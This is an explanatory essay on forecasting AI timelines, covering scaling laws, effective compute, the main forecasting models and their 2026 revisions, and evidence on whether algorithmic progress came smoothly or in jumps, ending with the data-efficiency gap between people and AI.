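# Forecasting AI Timelines When Learning Efficiency or Interpretability Could Improve Suddenly

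## How forecasts based on scaling work

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or matching top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. People have made such forecasts since at least the 1980s. Quantitative forecasts mostly rely on the fact that AI models have improved fairly steadily as developers trained them with more computing power, more data and better methods. Forecasters measure these trends, extend them, and estimate how far they must continue before AI reaches the stated level.

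Forecasts based on scaling work as long as the trends they extend continue, and two kinds of advance might break those trends. AI systems learn from far more data than people do, and someone may find a way to close much of that gap quickly. Researchers also understand only a little of what happens inside a trained network. If they understood more, they might be able to design better networks deliberately instead of relying mostly on trial and error, as they do today. How much either possibility should change a forecast depends on how the forecaster arrived at the date.

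### Compute, software and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs of a few years ago took around 10^25 operations, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of one hundred.

Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute produces, given current algorithms and data. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, software efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a reference year. For example, a model trained in 2028 with 10^27 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2026, has an effective compute of 10^28 operations in 2026 terms. Both measures depend on the test used to judge whether models are equally capable.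 A method that triples efficiency at predicting text may raise efficiency at programming by more or less than that.

The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to have the same effect. If the old method needs ten times as much compute to match the new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten, or one order of magnitude. Forecasters can then compare better methods and increases in compute on the same scale.

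What makes that scale usable is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponents a and b determine how fast each kind of error shrinks as N and D grow.

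Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind produced the best-known fit in 2022 by training over 400 language models, as Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* recounts. Their exponents were about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so doubling the parameters removes roughly a fifth of the size term, and doubling the data removes a little less than a fifth of the data term. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade size against data. With the best split, the error above the floor falls by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. This improvement is slow, but forecasters care more that it held over a wide range of models.

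A developer can lower the loss by raising N and D, or by finding a method that changes the constants. Effective compute expresses the gain from a better method as the increase in compute that would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

### From a requirement to a date

In nearly all of these forecasts, the forecaster estimates how much effective compute the capability needs, projects how fast effective compute will grow, and finds the year in which the projection reaches the requirement. Because growth factors multiply, it is easiest to work in orders of magnitude, which can be added.

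This illustrative baseline uses round numbers chosen for convenience, not estimates. Suppose the requirement is 6 orders of magnitude above today's effective compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year (0.60 orders of magnitude) and software efficiency grows by a factor of 3 (0.48 orders), effective compute grows by a factor of 12 (1.08 orders). Reaching the requirement would then take 6 / 1.08, or about 5.6 years.

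Both inputs affect the forecast, though not equally. If compute in the illustrative baseline only doubled each year, the forecast date would be 7.7 years away instead of 5.6. If the requirement were 12 orders of magnitude instead of 6, the date would be 11.1 years away, and at 3 orders it would be 2.8. There is decent historical data on compute trends, but no one has observed how much effective compute a future capability needs. Forecasters have to infer it, and they have tried three quite different methods.

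### Three ways to set the requirement

The oldest approach compares computers with the human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a second a brain performs and when computers would match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted 2010 in 1988 but revised the date to 2040 in 1999, while Kurzweil and Legg each settled on the late 2020s in about 2000. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain. Cotra also estimated how fast algorithms would improve and converted that improvement into extra training compute. The report's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

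That date is now mostly of historical interest. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which is closely related to the report, set its requirement in the same brain-based way and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. With Davidson's original settings, it gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then grew faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer growth figures the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of around a decade didn't reflect any new knowledge about brains. The analogy between brains and language models remains loose, since a brain learns with different machinery and from much less data.

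In its 2023 Direct Approach, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to forecast timelines without using the brain as a reference point. The approach assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's work on a task from a human's, the AI is as good as the human at that task. Epoch chose the task of writing scientific papers because it thought software would most likely transform the world by automating science.

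Epoch bases its forecast on how much text a judge, reading token by token, would need to tell whether a scientist or a model wrote it. The judge has to read more when the model is better. The amount can be calculated from the scaling law, because L − E, the error above the floor, is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. To be 90% sure, an ideal judge needs roughly 2.2/(L − E) tokens, where the loss is in natural-logarithm units and 2.2 is the logarithm of nine-to-one odds. Human judges need more tokens, so Epoch multiplies this figure by a "slowdown factor". It then picks a threshold, around the length of an average paper, and calculates the loss a model would need to reach it and the compute required for that loss.

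The forecast depends heavily on the slowdown factor, which Epoch did not measure. With DeepMind's exponents, changing the factor tenfold changes the compute requirement by about six and a half orders of magnitude, which is more than the entire distance in the illustrative baseline. When Convergence Analysis varied the slowdown factor and the threshold in Epoch's interactive model, the forecast dates changed considerably. The forecast also depends on the constants. Epoch later found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data, and correcting for them makes the forecast date earlier.

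To turn its compute requirement into a date, Epoch first ruled out the amounts of compute that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. It then projected spending on training, operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. For algorithmic efficiency, it started from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a rate researchers had estimated for computer vision. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch regards its requirement as an upper bound, since an AI might do good science without writing like a scientist, or might transform the world in some other way.

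The third yardstick is the length of task that AI can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives software tasks to AI agents and compares the results with how long human experts take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is shorter. METR (2026) reported that in the original dataset, the best models' horizon doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

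The AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses this trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The estimate depends on a guess about what horizon such an AI would have. The model then projects effective compute forward, allowing for slower growth in chips, money and energy, and for AI's own contribution to research. It also lets the horizon grow faster than exponentially. The reasoning is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the curve must rise sharply at some point. The model's median for the Automated Coder was 2029 with the settings of one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and late 2030 with those of another, Eli Lifland.

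Switching to a plain exponential and leaving the other settings unchanged moved Kokotajlo's date five years later, to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether the Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or one of a hundred years.

The time people take to complete a task is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts need the most precision for long tasks, but METR had measured human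 times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast date by only about 20 months, since it equals about five doublings at four months each. The gap is widening, however, which is a more serious problem for the forecasts. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than they implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extrapolate.

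### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast several times since. The table gives the authors' medians for the Automated Coder, including their adjustments to the model's output. The December figures are the versions the group restated in April.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
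| April 2026 | mid 2028 | – | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

Progress in programming drove the April revision. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, a judgment call made after seeing what a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do.

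By August the group was looking for a better measure, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's programmers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and took 20 as the level of an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is contestable. Anthropic's employees reported a geometric mean of 4 in a survey, while METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but thought its own result was too low.

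All three yardsticks gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the three were independent, because the same few people chose the inputs to each. The forecasts also had very wide ranges. Lifland's ran from a 10% chance by June 2027 to a 90% chance by October 2070.

A larger shift came in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. The chance of reaching that speedup by November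 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their August forecasts.

They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, yet its new date is earlier than two of the three August medians for the Automated Coder. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

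Much depends on evidence that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Other forecasters have revised their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step after that, because METR's findings concern AI research, and an AI that excels there might still be held up by a shortage of data in other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, which would make it weaker evidence that AI is taking over the research.

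Estimates outside this group are later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND from early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found prediction markets and compute-based models centered on the 2030s, and a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey dates from 2023, however, and its median had fallen by 13 years in just one year. Almost none of these forecasts can be checked yet, so the field has no track record to calibrate against, as Sarma and colleagues note. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe present systems as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

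### Where the method assumes there will be no jumps

A jump is a gain that arrives within about a year and would have taken several years at the previous trend. In the illustrative baseline, software efficiency triples each year, so three years of progress multiplies it by 27. A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 27, ready for use within a year, would count as a jump. A fivefold rise in efficiency over a year would be very good progress but not a jump. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is an acceleration but not yet a jump, because it delivers only two years of progress in one.

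Forecasters sometimes reason about jumps informally, but it is hard to find a place for them in the formal models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that most ways to reach full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to involve a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough.

The assumption is mainly in the growth term. The illustrative baseline triples software efficiency every year, whatever happens. Epoch's Direct Approach also assumes that algorithms improve smoothly, up to a ceiling. It applies the scaling law far outside the range of models to which DeepMind fitted it, which in effect assumes that the law's constants change only through this steady improvement. The AI Futures Model is more flexible because software progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. But the speedup comes from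 more and better research effort, and the model includes no separate event for a discovery that changes how AI systems learn. It also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

Wide forecast ranges do not account for sudden breakthroughs. The AI Futures Model produces its ranges by running many simulations with different settings, so progress is faster in some than in others. A fast simulation can give the same date that a breakthrough would have produced, but the simulations leave out futures that follow the ordinary trend for three years and then gain several years' worth of progress at once. In such a future, a forecaster would see nothing unusual before the jump.

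*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges the gap. In it, Kokotajlo asks whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes, and leaves the question open. Kokotajlo is unconvinced by most alleged limits of current AI but finds it plausible that models are limited because they do not keep learning on the job and need too much data. On either limit, progress so far might be only a small fraction of the distance to human level, or human level might be a few years away.

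Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Improving it shrinks the scaling law's data term, B/D^b, for the same D, so a model reaches a lower loss without more text.

Interpretability is the study of the computations a trained network performs internally. It could change AI timelines through interpretability-driven design, in which researchers use what they find inside a model to change its architecture, data or training.

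## Whether past software progress was smooth or came in jumps

In the illustrative baseline, software efficiency triples every year. If many small improvements produced that kind of growth in the past, it is reasonable to expect it to continue. But if most of it came from two or three discoveries, the trend is an average of rare large gains and years with little progress, and a forecaster who extends it is assuming there will be further discoveries.

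Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate of the trend in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, along with each model's size, training data and date, and fitted a version of the scaling law in which N and D each become more effective by a fixed percentage every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency would have improved 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Later papers usually quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.

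Nobody has observed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. This is unsurprising, because early researchers probably never used very large amounts of compute to train language models. Compute also rose almost steadily over time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods.

The main fit uses a fixed yearly growth rate, so it cannot show whether progress came in jumps. Ho and colleagues therefore let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Only a change in 2017 made a pronounced difference, and they had too little data to detect smaller changes.

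In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. When Ho and colleagues gave it a separate term in their formula, they found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. A 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, which is barely a jump. A 46-fold gain would equal nearly four years and would clearly be a jump. An earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown, which Ho and colleagues cite, suggests a gain toward the high end of that range. On English-to-French translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute.

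### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to break the 22,000-fold gain down into the contributions of individual changes. The researchers began with ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped each component for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

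Most components mattered little. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, improved it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the optimizer's adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

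Multiplying such factors together overstates the total. For the whole step from the older architecture to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern system suit one another, so an old part does more harm there than it did in its original setting. Even with published estimates for better datasets and other changes they had not tested, their total at small scale was about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

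Their explanation for most of the gap is that some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that their size changes with the amount of training compute. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, and it was the standard language model before the Transformer. For both architectures, the loss above the floor fell as a power of compute, C, but with different exponents:

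- Transformer: loss above the floor ∝ C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss above the floor ∝ C^−0.067

When a Transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold to match its loss, because the ratio of their scaling exponents, 0.093/0.067, is about 1.39, and 10^1.39 is about 24. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives about 77-fold. Neither reverting the components introduced after 2017 nor changing the optimizer changed the exponent much.

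Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing the model much faster than the dataset, with model size rising as C^0.73 and dataset size as C^0.27, where C is training compute. DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate, an approach now called Chinchilla scaling. For large training runs, the efficiency lost by following the older rule grew with the size of the run. By 2023, correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had really followed the older rule.

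The reconstruction for 2023 then has three parts:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the log gain. A factor of 6.5 still separates 3,360 from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their exponents might explain this gap.

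Small errors in the exponents can cause large errors in the estimated total, because the reconstruction extrapolates to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest of these experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain throughout that range, so the ranking of the causes is much more reliable than the size of the total.

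The comparison might also overstate or understate the gap between Transformers and LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the models worked with passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

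Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. This can be seen in a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. In a mixture of experts, only part of the network works on any given token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a constant factor of about two.

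Both figures are correct. In this example, nobody invents anything after the first model. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because developers keep using more compute, which an LSTM would use less efficiently. A forecaster who saw only the 63% figure might wrongly expect better methods to make next year's models 63% more efficient than this year's.

Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in software progress after 2018. This seems to count against jumps, because progress should have slowed if the Transformer had been a one-off gain. But a gain that grows with scale would hide a slowdown, since the same discovery would keep raising measured efficiency as compute grew. Their data cannot settle whether this happened, because versions of their formula with exponents that changed over time predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred version, which kept the exponents fixed.

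Forecasts that treat compute and software as separate sources of growth may then underestimate the delay from a slowdown in compute. In the illustrative baseline, slowing compute growth to a doubling each year delayed the date by about two years. If software efficiency growth depends partly on compute growth, it would slow too, and the delay would be longer.

How much the problem distorts AI companies' own figures depends on how they measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure it every few months. If they compare each new method with a recent one, an unchanged method shows no progress however much compute grows, and the distortion is small. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

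### Better data and better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, and Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of data. An experiment from September 2026 tested datasets directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

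Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, and better recipes gave only 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives 44-fold, but comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair gives 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains.

The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used the Transformer. The experiment therefore leaves out the largest discovery of the period and roughly measures the drift that followed it, meaning the steady progress that remains once jumps are removed. A 3.7-fold gain from six years of recipe changes also fits the ablations, in which Gundlach and colleagues found that most changes since the Transformer had small effects.

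Both figures might differ at the scale of a leading AI company. Careful data filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Many recipe changes are meant to stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments with small models don't measure. The benchmarks also limit the results, because the best training data for answering easy general-knowledge questions may differ from the best data for programming or mathematics.

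In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, competitors race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset. The results show a similar rate of progress without any change in the data. Efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, mostly through small steps. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at that model size.

### Reasoning models and the years since 2023

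Both long-run estimates stop in 2023, just before developers changed how they train models. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as correct answers or working code. Reasoning models get much more reinforcement learning, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. This extra training does not improve pretraining loss, so a measure of software progress based on that loss does not capture the resulting gains.

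Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, although they also cost much more to run. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show the effect when pretraining is nearly the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has a clearly lower loss than either but scores 137, below o1.

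The gain may be larger than tenfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They used families of Meta's Llama models, which differ in size but share a training recipe, to estimate how capability rises with compute. On their scale, o1 is 0.51 above GPT-4o, and capability rises by about 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The step from GPT-4o to o1 therefore equals the gain from about 21 times as much compute (e^(0.51/0.168)). That figure uses the average across the Llama families, and individual families give figures from 13 to 70. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so they may overstate the capability of models trained to reason.

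The same method puts overall software progress at a sixfold gain in efficiency per year, equivalent to frontier capability rising by 0.297 a year with compute held fixed. Estimates from the three Llama families again differ so much that the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The method also assumes that a gain is equally large at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

Reasoning models seem to have raised both the level of AI capabilities and the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration happened at OpenAI rather than across the industry, and that Anthropic had a separate one of about the same size in late 2025. If both came from reasoning training,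 the same discovery sped up progress at two leading companies more than a year apart, which would make a jump look smoother in industry-wide data. It would also mean that some of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic was a delayed effect of reasoning training, and that AI contributed less to the research than METR guessed.

Training after pretraining still accounts for much of the improvement. Ivanov finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises 52% as fast as the best models' capability. It is unclear whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

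In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of them.

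Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI used 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate for any model. McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. If so, outsiders have attributed some gains to extra compute that came from better methods, and software progress has been faster than they thought.

McCandlish's statements are weaker evidence on whether that progress was smooth. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling, published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curves end with three unreleased models. 机器之心 describes the last of them, from November, as having a sharply lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The difference could come from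 a jump in software efficiency or from a much larger training run, and we can't tell which without knowing the model's training compute.

### Why the estimates differ

The annual rates range from less than twofold to sixfold, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | How performance is measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | about 2.8 |
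| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, compared with LSTMs | about 2.1 |
| Yearly recipes and datasets | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.57 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | Loss at fixed size and data | about 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | about 6 (1 to 50) |

The two estimates whose periods include the Transformer's arrival are higher than the two that start after it. The higher two also describe much larger training runs, where gains that depend on scale are bigger. The sixfold estimate is the only one that covers both large models and the difficult benchmarks where reinforcement learning helps most.

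The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than any of these rates, but it is a poor guide to training efficiency. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that it has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. That drop reflects cheaper chips as well as better software, and probably also distillation, in which developers train small, cheap models to imitate large ones.

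Some skeptics think training efficiency never grew at a fast exponential rate. They estimate that core learning algorithms have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. They attribute the rest of the progress to better data, longer inputs, engineering that keeps ever larger clusters of chips busy, and new kinds of training whose benefit is hard to express as saved compute. They especially doubt a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithms improve efficiency about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years.

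The cost of reproducing GPT-2 is one test of the skeptics' view. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its benchmark score for $73, roughly 600 times less. If cheaper hardware accounts for about a tenfold reduction, then data, algorithms and engineering together account for the remaining 60-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year. This fits the skeptics' view, but GPT-2 is a small model, so gains that depend on scale would be small for it in any case.

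Critics of this view reply that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of innovations, while recent Chinese models alone combine dozens more. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, may double efficiency by itself. Most of these methods are too recent to affect the estimates for 2012 to 2023, but they matter for the current rate. Amodei may also have meant the current rate, not an average over seven years.

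Another objection is that reinforcement learning should count as a gain in efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. The same goes for synthetic data, since better algorithms make it useful. Ho has since accepted the main point about scale-dependence but questioned how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

Much of this disagreement is over what counts as an algorithmic improvement. A forecaster can instead ask which kinds of progress are likely to continue. Engineering gains are limited, because chips cannot be more than fully used and filtering the same web pages more carefully must eventually stop helping. The replies do not refute the skeptics' strongest point, which is that progress could have been steady even with very few important discoveries.

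### How much of the trend consists of past jumps

The 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two changes overstates the share that came in jumps. A jump has to arrive within about a year, and much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only as developers trained larger models. At 2017 budgets the advantage was about 77-fold, or 1.9 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude in their reconstruction. By this estimate, a little over half of the log gain came as a jump. Even this estimate assumes an immediate switch, though developers took time to adopt the new architecture.

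A rough range comes from adding reasoning models as a tenfold gain and extending each estimate to 2025 at its own rate of drift:

- With the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, and 1.57-fold a year since 2023, the Transformer and reasoning models together supply 2.9 of 4.9 orders of magnitude, or about 60%.
- With the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, continued at 2.8-fold a year, they supply 1.9 of 6.2 orders, or about 30%.

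A forecaster who uses the lower figure for steady progress will find more jumps in the same history. At 2.8-fold a year, each of the two discoveries was equal to only about two years of progress, which is hardly "several years at the previous trend". At 1.57-fold a year, the same tenfold gain from reasoning models was equal to five years.

In the illustrative baseline, past jumps are assumed to account for 30% to 60% of the log growth in software efficiency, which would make the drift 2.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. Anyone who extends the full threefold rate is already assuming that discoveries on the scale of the Transformer and reasoning models will keep arriving about as often as they have since 2012.

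## How much less data people need than AI, and what the gap shows

People learn from far less data than AI systems do, which is the best reason to think that researchers could still make a discovery as large as the Transformer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, says recent progress may have done little to close this gap. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, not because they learn more from each example. The experiment on yearly recipes and datasets also suggests this, since better data helped much more than better recipes.

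### Words, driving and robots

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million times as much. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion.

However, these ratios compare different levels of skill. A frontier model ends up with more facts, languages and programming tools than any adult, and it predicts text better than people do. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to reach only an ordinary adult's level. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, avoids this problem by comparing children and models at similar amounts of data. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million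 words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words produces nonsense. The child is clearly ahead, but this comparison doesn't show how many times more data the model would need to catch up.

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if 16 years of everyday physical experience also count as training, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla, whose customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to only about 70 times those waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive.

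The gap looks similar in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work.

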